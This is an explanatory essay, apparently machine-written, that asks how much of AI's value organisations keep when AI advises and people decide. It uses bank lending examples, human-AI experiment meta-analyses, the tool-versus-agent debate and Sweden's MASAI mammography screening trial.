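# How much of AI's competitive value is kept when it advises and humans decide

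## What is being compared, and how to measure it

Organisations use artificial intelligence in decisions in two broad ways. Either the software makes a recommendation and a person decides, or the software's output is the decision. Banks, hospitals, retailers, investment funds and armed forces use some mix of the two. The mix affects how fast they act, how many cases they can handle, and who can catch a mistake.

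A bank could handle a small bakery owner's application for a $15,000 loan in three ways. A loan officer working alone could read the accounts, check the credit record, perhaps telephone the applicant, and approve or reject the loan. The same officer could use an AI system that shows an estimate, such as a 4% chance of default, and a recommendation to approve, which the officer can follow or ignore. Or the system could score the application and approve the loan without the officer, and the bank would send the money a few minutes later.

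Showing a bank officer an AI recommendation adds the AI's analysis to the decision. If the bank then removes the officer, the same model still scores the same file, so only the authority to act on the score changes. These two steps are easy to confuse, and a bank that gained a great deal by adopting AI may have gained nearly all of it from the analysis.

### Who decides

In advisory use, the AI makes recommendations and a person makes each final decision, free to depart from the recommendation. Under delegated authority, the AI's output takes effect without a person approving each decision. At a lender that delegates loan decisions to AI, people may still choose the model, write the lending policy and read the monthly default figures, but no one approves individual loans.

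Few banks would hand all their loan decisions to an AI at once. With bounded delegation, the AI decides alone within set limits (type of case, size, dose, confidence) and people decide the rest. The bank might let the system approve any loan under $10,000 with a predicted default risk below 3%. The bakery's application fails both conditions, so it would go to an officer. With exception review, the AI's decisions take effect by default unless a rule or a signal sends the case to a person, for instance because the stated income does not match the bank statements. Under both arrangements, the bank has delegated to the AI every case that no person sees. A bank using either one could truthfully say that it keeps humans in the loop, so it is worth asking which humans are involved and for which loans.

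Authority can also be partial. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats delegation as a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the organisation follows its established reference process, at 1 it follows the AI, and in between it takes a weighted average of the two. If the AI proposes a credit limit of $10,000, the reference process gives $6,000 and the AI's weight is 0.25, the customer gets $7,000. Averaging works for amounts but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to perform surgery. Dixon also distinguishes an AI system's evidence, its recommendation and its reported confidence, and argues that high reported confidence is a poor reason to give a system more authority. This point applies more widely than the weighting method. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that adjusted the weight as evidence came in did best in most conditions, but when the AI was persistently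 poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference process did better.

An organisation can also delegate decisions to AI without admitting it. Under nominal approval, a person formally decides but approves nearly everything without real examination, so the AI decides in practice. The organisation chart shows advisory use, but the loan decisions are the same as they would be under delegated authority and take longer.

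### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A subordinate can gain real authority by being better informed. His boss keeps the formal authority to overrule him, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she does better to approve his proposal than to risk picking something worse.

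In their model a subordinate looks for a project to recommend. With some probability he learns what every available project is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The boss investigates too, with her own probability of success. When she is informed she picks her favourite project, and when she isn't she approves the one he recommends.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the formal right to decide is worth. Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. He is informed 90% of the time and she is informed 30% of the time. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, she can expect 80.4 if she keeps formal authority and 75 if she gives it away, so the right to decide is worth 5.4. If other work leaves her informed only 5% of the time, the figures become 73.4 and 72.5, and the right is worth 0.9. Formal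 authority makes a difference only when both of them are informed, because otherwise whoever is informed gets their way.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a fair description of how advisory use turns into nominal approval, with the loan officer as the boss and the AI system as the subordinate. Overload and urgency, both typical of a busy lending desk, are among the conditions they list that move real authority down to the subordinate. The sooner a decision will lose its value, the less carefully the boss investigates, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without looking.

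They also describe contingent delegation, which is very close to exception review. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can stop the project afterwards, but stopping it has a cost, so she does it only when the damage exceeds that cost. A bank that reviews loans after paying them out is in the same position and will let small mistakes stand.

The analogy fails in two ways. In the model, the main benefit of delegation is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to gather information. Most of that benefit disappears when the subordinate is software, because a credit model analyzes an application just as thoroughly whether or not a loan officer can reject its score. The second difference matters more for the cases in medicine, lending and elsewhere. An informed boss in the model knows exactly what each project is worth and so never overrules a good proposal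 by mistake, but real loan officers do make that mistake.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates who expect a refusal stop making proposals. Software can distort the count in the same way, because a model trained on bank officers' past decisions will seldom recommend anything they would refuse. A low override rate is therefore compatible with an excellent AI, with one that only recommends what the officers already favor, and with officers who have stopped reading the files. To find out which it has, a bank could add files with known faults to the queue and count how many the officers send back.

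### The advisory share

Let V_0 be the value that an organisation gets from a set of decisions when people make them unaided, V_adv the value when people make them with the AI's advice, and V_del the value when the AI makes them. The advisory share is

S = (V_adv − V_0) / (V_del − V_0)

or, in words, the gain from advisory use over unaided people, divided by the gain from delegated authority over unaided people. It is this reference's own yardstick and not an established statistic.

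Suppose a batch of applications earns the bank 100 when its officers work unaided, 115 when they have the AI's advice and 120 when the AI decides alone. Advice adds 15 and delegation adds 20, so S is 15/20, or 0.75. The bank can leave the decisions with its officers and still get three-quarters of the gain from delegation.

The value can be money, correct diagnoses or anything else, provided that it is the same thing in all three arrangements and covers the same cases. V_del has to be net of losses from the AI's own errors, which short trials tend to understate when the worst errors are rare. For example, an AI might produce 130 in an ordinary year but have a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a failure that loses 1,000. That risk lowers the average by 10, which gives the 120 above. A one-year trial would most likely miss the failure and record 130, and S would come out at 0.5.

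S also depends on whether payroll is counted. The figures of 100, 115 and 120 leave out the cost of the officers. If the officers cost 10 for the batch and the AI costs almost nothing, the three values become 90, 105 and 120, and S falls from 0.75 to 0.5 even though every loan decision is the same. A study that scores only the quality of decisions will therefore make advisory use look better than one that also counts salaries.

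### Why advice and authority give different results

With payroll left out, the difference between V_adv and V_del comes down to four things:

V_adv = V_del + private information gain − override loss − delay loss − volume loss

Start with the AI deciding everything, then put the loan officer back in and see what changes.

Private information means relevant facts that the human decider has and the AI does not. The officer may know that the bakery had a bad winter because the council dug up the street, and that the street is open again, while the model has only the fact of the bad winter. The bank gains only if the officer uses this knowledge to approve a sound loan that the model would have turned down. Automation bias makes that less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when the output is wrong.

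Override loss is the value lost when people reject or alter recommendations that were better than their own choice. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Dixon notes in a review of the research that people sometimes rely on algorithms too much, and sometimes too little after watching one make an error.

Overrides produce both the gain and the loss. An officer who overrides a recommendation cannot be sure at the time whether the reason is a real fact or a hunch, and a bank that forbids overrides prevents both kinds. Whether to allow them depends on how much they gain or lose as well as how often they are wrong. If 40 of every 100 overrides each gain 3 and the other 60 each lose 1, most are mistakes, but the bank is still 60 better off for allowing them.

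Delay loss is the value lost because a decision waits for a person. For example, the baker may accept another bank's offer in the meantime. The loss depends far more on the decision than on the AI. If a mortgage has to wait three weeks for a surveyor anyway, an officer's two-hour review causes no delay loss.

Volume loss is the value lost because people can review only some of the decisions the AI could make well. A file counts toward volume loss only if no officer ever reviews it. If an officer reviews it later, the loss counts as delay. Counting a file under both would exaggerate the case for delegation.

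The bank's 115 might then break down as 120, plus 4 for private information, minus 5 for bad overrides, minus 1 for delay and minus 3 for volume. Many other combinations also give 115, and they call for different remedies. Better training might reduce the loss from bad overrides, but only more staff, quicker reviews or some delegation will reduce the loss from volume.

### When the ratio misleads

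S can exceed 1. If private information is worth 9, bad overrides cost 3, delay costs 1 and the officers can review every file, V_adv is 125 and S is 1.25. Officers advised by the AI then do better than either the officers or the AI alone, which is the definition of human-AI synergy. Researchers have found it in laboratory experiments on some tasks but not others.

The ratio becomes unstable when delegation adds little. Suppose unaided officers earn 100 and the AI earns 102. If advised officers earn 101, S is 0.5, and if they earn 103, it is 1.5. A difference of two points in either direction could easily be noise in a year's lending, so S deserves no weight in a case like this, where the choice of whether to delegate hardly matters.

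S is meaningless when the AI is worse than people. If the AI alone would earn 90 and the officers alone 100, advice that raises the officers to 105 gives an S of −0.5, as though it had done harm. Confusing advice that lowers them to 85 gives an S of 1.5, as though it had helped a great deal. In such cases only the three raw values are worth quoting.

A high advisory share, S, can also come from nominal approval. If officers approve every recommendation, the bank has in effect delegated the decisions. There is no private information gain and no override loss, so V_adv equals V_del minus the cost of the waiting and the unread files, and S may be close to 1. An S near 1 therefore shows that a bank can keep the value of delegation while a person signs off. To tell whether it can also keep that value while a person decides, we need to know how often officers override the AI and with what results.

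### What fifty reviewers can do

The loss in volume is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a day and has 50 reviewers, who each work 8 hours a day and spend 5 minutes on a file. Each reviewer finishes 96 files a day, and all 50 finish 4,800, so the backlog grows by 5,200 files a day.

To review every file, the bank would need 105 reviewers, or the same 50 would have to spend only 2.4 minutes on each. The second option is cheaper and no rule forbids it, so careful review can turn into nominal approval without anyone deciding that it should.

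The effect on the advisory share can be large even if people and AI judge each file equally well. Suppose an unaided officer needs 12 minutes a file, so that fifty officers handle 2,000 a day, and each decided application is worth 1. Then V_0 is 2,000, V_adv is 4,800 and V_del is 10,000, so S is only 0.35 although advice more than doubles the bank's output.

That result depends heavily on every file being worth the same. If most of the value lies in a few hundred large loans, fifty reviewers can see all of those with time to spare, and the volume loss shrinks to the value of the small ones. This makes bounded delegation attractive, since the AI takes 5,200 small routine loans and people keep the 4,800 where their attention is worth most.

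### Tools, oracles and agents

The question of how much AI can achieve through advice alone came out of an argument about safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best serve some objective, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another.

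Karnofsky thought that almost any software could run as a tool or as an agent, since working out the best action and carrying it out are separable steps, and that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer. To the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals, he replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was security against such people. He did not claim that building agents would gain them nothing. He also expected tools to be given more autonomy gradually. When discussing how a tool might gather data, he suggested a form of bounded delegation, in which particular steps of human review would be dropped once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

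According to LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Karnofsky for the institute, argued that a tool would share many of an agent's specification and safety problems.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offered a finer classification: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. Genies and sovereigns might also have a preview function that describes what they are about to do, which would bring them close to advisory use if a person had to consent. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, briefly discusses the burdens of oversight. Somebody has to be present to give consent, which could limit how many such systems anyone can run. Checking in once a day would add little burden, but needing a person to understand every internal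 choice could make the system very slow. The guide raises the concern that these burdens, even if small relative to the value of avoiding a catastrophe, might still be too large for well-overseen systems to compete with more autonomous ones.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern turned that worry into a prediction that users will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The economic part of the argument rests on premises that can be tested against real cases.

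One argument is about speed. The slowest step in a process limits the whole, so if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the software can at most double its speed. The arithmetic is right, but in the accounting above this is a claim about delay loss, and it matters only where being twice as fast is worth something.

Another argument is that human intervention eventually does more harm than good as the AI improves. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they left most of the work to the program but still added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. If that is right, the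 advisory share in chess began above 1 and fell below it. Chess favors the argument, though, because both players and both programs see the whole board, so the humans have no private information about the position. Gwern also cites airline accidents, most of which now involve human error. This is weaker evidence, because a count of accidents leaves out the flights on which a pilot corrected the autopilot. A related claim is that overseers lose skills they rarely use, as drivers who follow satellite navigation do, so their private information and their ability to act on it both decline over time.

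Volume also matters, because a successful automated system grows faster than its owners can recruit people to watch it. Gwern cites the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots, and sees signs that operational pressure was turning human control into rubber-stamping.

The last premise is that people want outcomes and regard advice as a poor substitute, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than receive good directions to it. That is true, but it is mostly about the labour of carrying out a decision. A person can approve a decision and leave all of that labour to software, as when a loan officer presses a key and the bank's systems draw up the contract and send the money. Karnofsky's word "execute" covers both deciding and doing, and Gwern's premise inherits the ambiguity. Much less of the premise applies once software does the work after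 a person has approved it.

Gwern grants that unusual situations, regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the move to agents. Some of these belong in V_del. The essay cites the trading firm Knight Capital as proof that fast traders cannot keep many humans in the loop. But the firm's automated system ran up heavy losses before anyone could stop it, so the case is just as good an example of how much a firm can lose by leaving humans out.

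Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) took the contrary view. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes it, Drexler expected a collection of separate AI services, each doing its own task, like Google Translate or the Go program AlphaGo, with no general agent pursuing goals of its own. This disagreement is about what sort of system people will build, which is a separate question from who approves a decision. A fixed formula that approves small loans automatically has delegated authority even though it isn't an agent, while a highly capable agent is in advisory use if every proposal it makes goes to a committee. Drexler could therefore be right about the systems even if banks and armies delegate a great deal to them.

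The essay also argues that systems that can choose their own actions and data become more capable than systems that only answer questions. Much of this argument concerns training, and a bank can use a model trained this way only for advice. But if a system learns from the results of its own live decisions, delegation might produce a better model after a few years, and an advisory share calculated with one model at one date would not reflect the difference.

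## Laboratory experiments with people, AI, and people advised by AI

Calculating an advisory share requires three values from the same task: the results of people alone, people with AI advice, and the AI alone. Few organisations have measured all three, but researchers have done so in laboratory experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis. They included original experiments, published in English between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several conditions or scored the results in several ways. In more than 95% of the systems,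 a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly apply to AI used as an advisor.

The experiments measured different things, such as the percentage of correct answers or the size of an error. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If advised people get 69% of answers right on average, unaided people get 55%, and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, g is about 0.7. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

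### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

On average, people with AI did much better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23, interval -0.39 to -0.07).

The averages combine very different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 121 comparisons where people did better alone, people advised by the AI outperformed unadvised people by g = 0.46. In the 249 where the AI did better alone, advised people did worse than the AI by g = 0.54.

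Those 249 comparisons matter most here, because an organisation has little reason to delegate a task that its staff do better. In them, advised people beat unaided people by 0.74. Adding the AI's 0.54 lead over advised people puts the whole gain from delegation at 1.28, so the advisory share is 0.74/1.28, or 0.58. This figure is rough, because the two values of g come from dividing by different spreads and an average over many experiments need not match the share in any of them. It may also be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helped people.

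In one experiment, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong gave people two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and advised people 69%, which is an advisory share of 0.78. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and advised people 90%. The advisory share is meaningless for the birds because the AI was worse than the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. This fits both results, but they did not test it.

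The type of task also mattered. When people chose among options or gave a number, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a piece of text, the combination did better (g = 0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval runs from -0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, despite the large amount of research on both.

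Only three of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. One of them, by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, tested a form of bounded delegation. Their model classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to a person. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI alone. Three experiments are too few to show how often this would work, but this result shows that full delegation to an AI isn't always best.

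### Old AI and newer AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments in this meta-analysis predate today's leading language models and mostly used classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, covers far more experiments, apparently mostly with generative AI, and finds almost the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone (interval -0.52 to -0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown. There had been some reason to expect it to disappear, because the combination fell 0.56 short in the 2020 papers but was 0.11 ahead in the 2023 papers, although the interval for 2023 includes zero.

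The follow-up has 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 that also tested the AI alone. The advisory share therefore cannot be calculated for more than nine-tenths of the newer evidence. The AI may have helped a great deal in those experiments, but it might have done even better without the person.

As AI models improve, they overtake people at more tasks, which also changes which of the older results apply. Combining people with AI produced gains on tasks where people were better and losses on tasks where the AI was better. A bank that saw synergy with its 2021 credit model may therefore see none with the next one.

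### Why advised people fall short

An advised person has the AI's recommendation and her own knowledge too, so it is odd that she should do worse than the AI. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain this by splitting the effect of advice into two parts:

error without advice − error with advice = value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

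The value of the AI's information is how much a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge as the person would gain from seeing the advice. The behavioural penalty is the extra error from people combining the advice with their own knowledge imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the value, advice makes people's decisions worse.

They study an imperfection called correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what one already knows. Suppose a loan officer has to estimate a bakery's profit for next year from three equally reliable pieces of evidence: bakeries of this size typically make $60,000, the accounts point to $90,000, and the card-payment records point to $30,000. The best estimate is the average, $60,000.

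The officer knows the typical figure and has read the accounts, so on her own she would estimate $75,000. The AI has read the accounts and the card records, and shows her their average, $60,000. She gives this figure double weight because she knows it rests on two pieces of evidence, but she forgets that one of them is the accounts she has already read. Her new estimate is (60 + 90 + 60 + 60)/4, or $67,500, which counts the accounts twice.

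Suppose that, over many loans, each piece of evidence has an average squared error of 1 and the errors are unrelated. The officer's average squared error is then 0.5 alone and 0.375 with advice. An AI that decides alone, and also knows the typical figure, has an error of 0.333. The AI's information could therefore reduce the error by 0.167, but the behavioural penalty of 0.042 limits the reduction to 0.125. The advisory share is 0.125 divided by 0.167, or 0.75, and the remaining quarter is override loss in the accounting of the previous section.

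Now suppose the AI's two pieces of evidence are the card records and the tax filings, neither of which the officer has seen. She combines them in the same way, but this time she is right to treat them as new. Her error falls to 0.25, the AI's error alone is still 0.333, and the advisory share is 1.5. Neither she nor the AI is more accurate alone than before, and the only change is in how much of the AI's evidence she already had.

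Amin and colleagues call that fraction the overlap. It was one-half in the first example and zero in the second. When the overlap is below one-half, advice helps even a person who neglects the correlation. When it is above one-half, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger AI is worth consulting. Their model also implies that tests of the AI alone can be a poor guide to its value as an adviser. For example, if the next version of the AI reads accounts better, but the officer already reads them well, the improvement adds more to the value of delegation than to the value of advice.

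Amin and colleagues conclude that, with any overlap above zero, an improving AI eventually does better alone than the person it advises. This assumes that she never learns to discount what she already knows. If she combined the evidence correctly, she would never do worse than the AI alone. The argument is purely theoretical, and they leave it to others to measure the overlap in real professions. People also misuse advice in other ways, such as by ignoring it.

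### Keeping the judgments independent

If people are bad at weighing advice, an organisation could instead use a fixed rule to combine their judgments with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one such rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise a second person, also working unaided, breaks the tie.

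They took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest, and calculated what the rule would have produced for every possible pair of people. The rule beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points (interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The improvement comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about 34 in every 100. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. Advised people mostly stuck to their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they got about 17.5 of the 34 cases right. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong,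 so they got about 21 right.

So the tiebreakers recovered nearly all of the override loss, but they did no better than following the AI every time, which would also have given 21. These figures give an advisory share for ordinary advice of (17.5 − 13)/(21 − 13), or about 0.57. Other figures in the same paper imply a share nearer 0.4, so "about half" is as precise as the data allow. The agreement between 0.57 and the meta-analysis's 0.58 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper and the meta-analysis include some of the same experiments.

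When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI. The rule therefore suits tasks where the AI is usually right and its mistakes are no more serious than a person's. It also did worse than some forms of advice with explanations in the hotel-review task, where unaided people were barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

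It also takes more labour. A second person had to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the improvement may come from the extra person rather than the independence. At the bank in the previous section, an unaided officer needs 12 minutes a file and an advised one needs 5. If a third of files need a second officer, the rule takes an average of 16 minutes a file, and fifty officers get through 1,500 files a day instead of 4,800. A bank would have to value accuracy very highly to accept that. The rule would add much less labour in hospitals where two specialists already read each scan.

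The rule also differs somewhat from advisory use in who has the final say. The AI never decides alone, because an answer stands only if at least one person reached it independently. But the AI has a vote, so it and the second officer can together overrule the first.

### Learning when to trust the AI

A less expensive remedy might be to let people learn how good the AI is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether the 74 papers in the meta-analysis gave participants any chance to learn. Most did not. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback on which answers were correct.

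When people received feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and when they didn't, the combination did worse (g = -0.17). The estimated effect of feedback was 0.34, with an interval from -0.01 to 0.69, so feedback may have no effect.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a g of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a g of -0.31. This makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people need to see some results before they can tell which explanations to believe. It might also be why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis.

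The evidence is thin, however. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 comparisons, and its own interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, but the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other characteristics one at a time. In three datasets that recorded every answer in order, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

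Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to teach anything. A loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid. A radiologist who gets biopsy results within a week can learn much more easily.

### From the laboratory to an organisation

The advisory share of about half in these experiments measures only how much people lose by misusing advice when they have time to consider every case and know little that the AI doesn't. All 370 comparisons in the meta-analysis come from laboratory or online settings. Real organisations differ from these settings in some ways that raise the share and in others that lower it.

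The laboratory figure is too low for many jobs because the people in experiments lack private information. In a typical experiment, the person and the AI look at the same image or read the same text, whereas a loan officer who has visited an applicant's bakery knows things that are not in the file. The laboratory figure is a better guide to work such as reading scans, where most of the evidence is on the screen, though even there a doctor may have talked to the patient.

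The experiments involve no time or volume pressure, which makes the figure too high. Delay carries no penalty and every case gets a human decision, so delay loss and volume loss are zero by design. Either loss can outweigh everything the experiments measure, as volume loss did in the earlier example of fifty reviewers.

Low stakes probably make the measured advisory share too low, though this is less certain. Participants had a performance-based incentive in 141 of the comparisons and none in 88, and information on incentives is missing for the other 141. People with little to lose may not bother to check the AI's answer against their own. But a doctor who could be sued might check more carefully, or might reject sound advice because it is harder to defend. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth keeping to catch rare,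 very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. Ignoring how serious those errors are makes the AI working alone look better than it is, and so lowers the advisory share.

The short tasks could bias the share either way. Thirty cases are too few to learn an AI's weaknesses, so experienced staff with good feedback might do better than the participants did. Thirty cases are also too few for anyone to become bored, stop reading the files or lose the skill of judging them unaided. After a year of good recommendations, an officer may give only nominal approval, which would push the measured share towards 1.

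## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Radiologists find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women screened, so they spend nearly all their reading time on healthy women. Unlike in the laboratory experiments, the patients and the workload are real, and biopsies show which readings were correct.

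Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second can see what the first concluded. They either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and they can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It also takes more time from radiologists, who are in short supply.

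Lång and colleagues ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial to test whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or a procedure that used AI.

### One reader or two

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The makers had set the scale to put roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.

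The radiologists saw the score before they started reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, which the radiologists switched on only after looking at the image without them. The program flagged about the top 1% of women as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score first, which makes automation bias more likely. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk.

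The AI therefore had delegated authority over the routing. Its score determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram, and nobody approved that choice. The AI only advised on whether to recall a woman, and a radiologist looked at every mammogram.

The radiologists clearly used their authority to overrule the AI. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra high risk. Lång and colleagues report that the program flagged 490 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The radiologists recalled 189 of those flagged, and 136 of the women recalled had cancer. Recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 recalls, increasing the total by 35%. Some of those 301 women may have had cancers that appeared later, so some overrides may have been wrong.

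Whoever decides how many radiologists read a mammogram still influences the verdict. If only one reads it and misses a tumour, there is no second reader to catch it.

### More cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the other group. The detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was similar, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other.

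A screening programme can find more cancers without doing patients much good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

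MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It aimed to show that the AI procedure led to at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one, a margin chosen in advance. The ratio of the AI group's interval-cancer rate to the other group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. This matches the counts (82 against 93), but the confidence interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

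Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The improvement in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but the total was 420 in the group screened with AI and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. The remaining difference of 65 must reflect some mixture of chance, tumours that the next screening round would have found anyway, and tumours that would never have mattered. The formula for sensitivity counts all 65 as successes.

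The types of cancer suggest that earlier detection explains a good part of the gap. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The next screening round should give a clearer answer, and Lång told AuntMinnieEurope in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team plans to study that round.

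MASAI was not designed to show whether AI saves lives, and it tested only one AI program, with one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, programmes in Denmark (8.2 per 1,000 with AI against 7.0 without) and Germany (6.7 against 5.7) also found more cancers with AI, but neither assigned women at random.

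The bigger gap for estimating the advisory share is that MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone. It also had no group in which a single radiologist read without AI, so it cannot separate the benefit of the routing from the benefit of the scores and marks. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, helps with the second problem because one radiologist reads each mammogram in Korea. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support there raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, with no significant change in recalls. That gain did not involve routing, so advice alone can evidently help find more cancers.

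### What the last reader costs

Radiologists in MASAI made 207 readings per 100 women under ordinary double reading and 115 with AI, counting consensus meetings. Full delegation to the AI would have saved all 207. Routing saved 92, or 44% of the maximum, without the AI giving any verdicts. The share of time saved was probably somewhat lower, because the AI removed second readings of the easier mammograms, but nobody timed the readings.

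The results by score show what the clinic might gain by removing the last reader too. The figures, from Lång and colleagues, cover the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except 306 whom the program failed to score.

| AI score | Women | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

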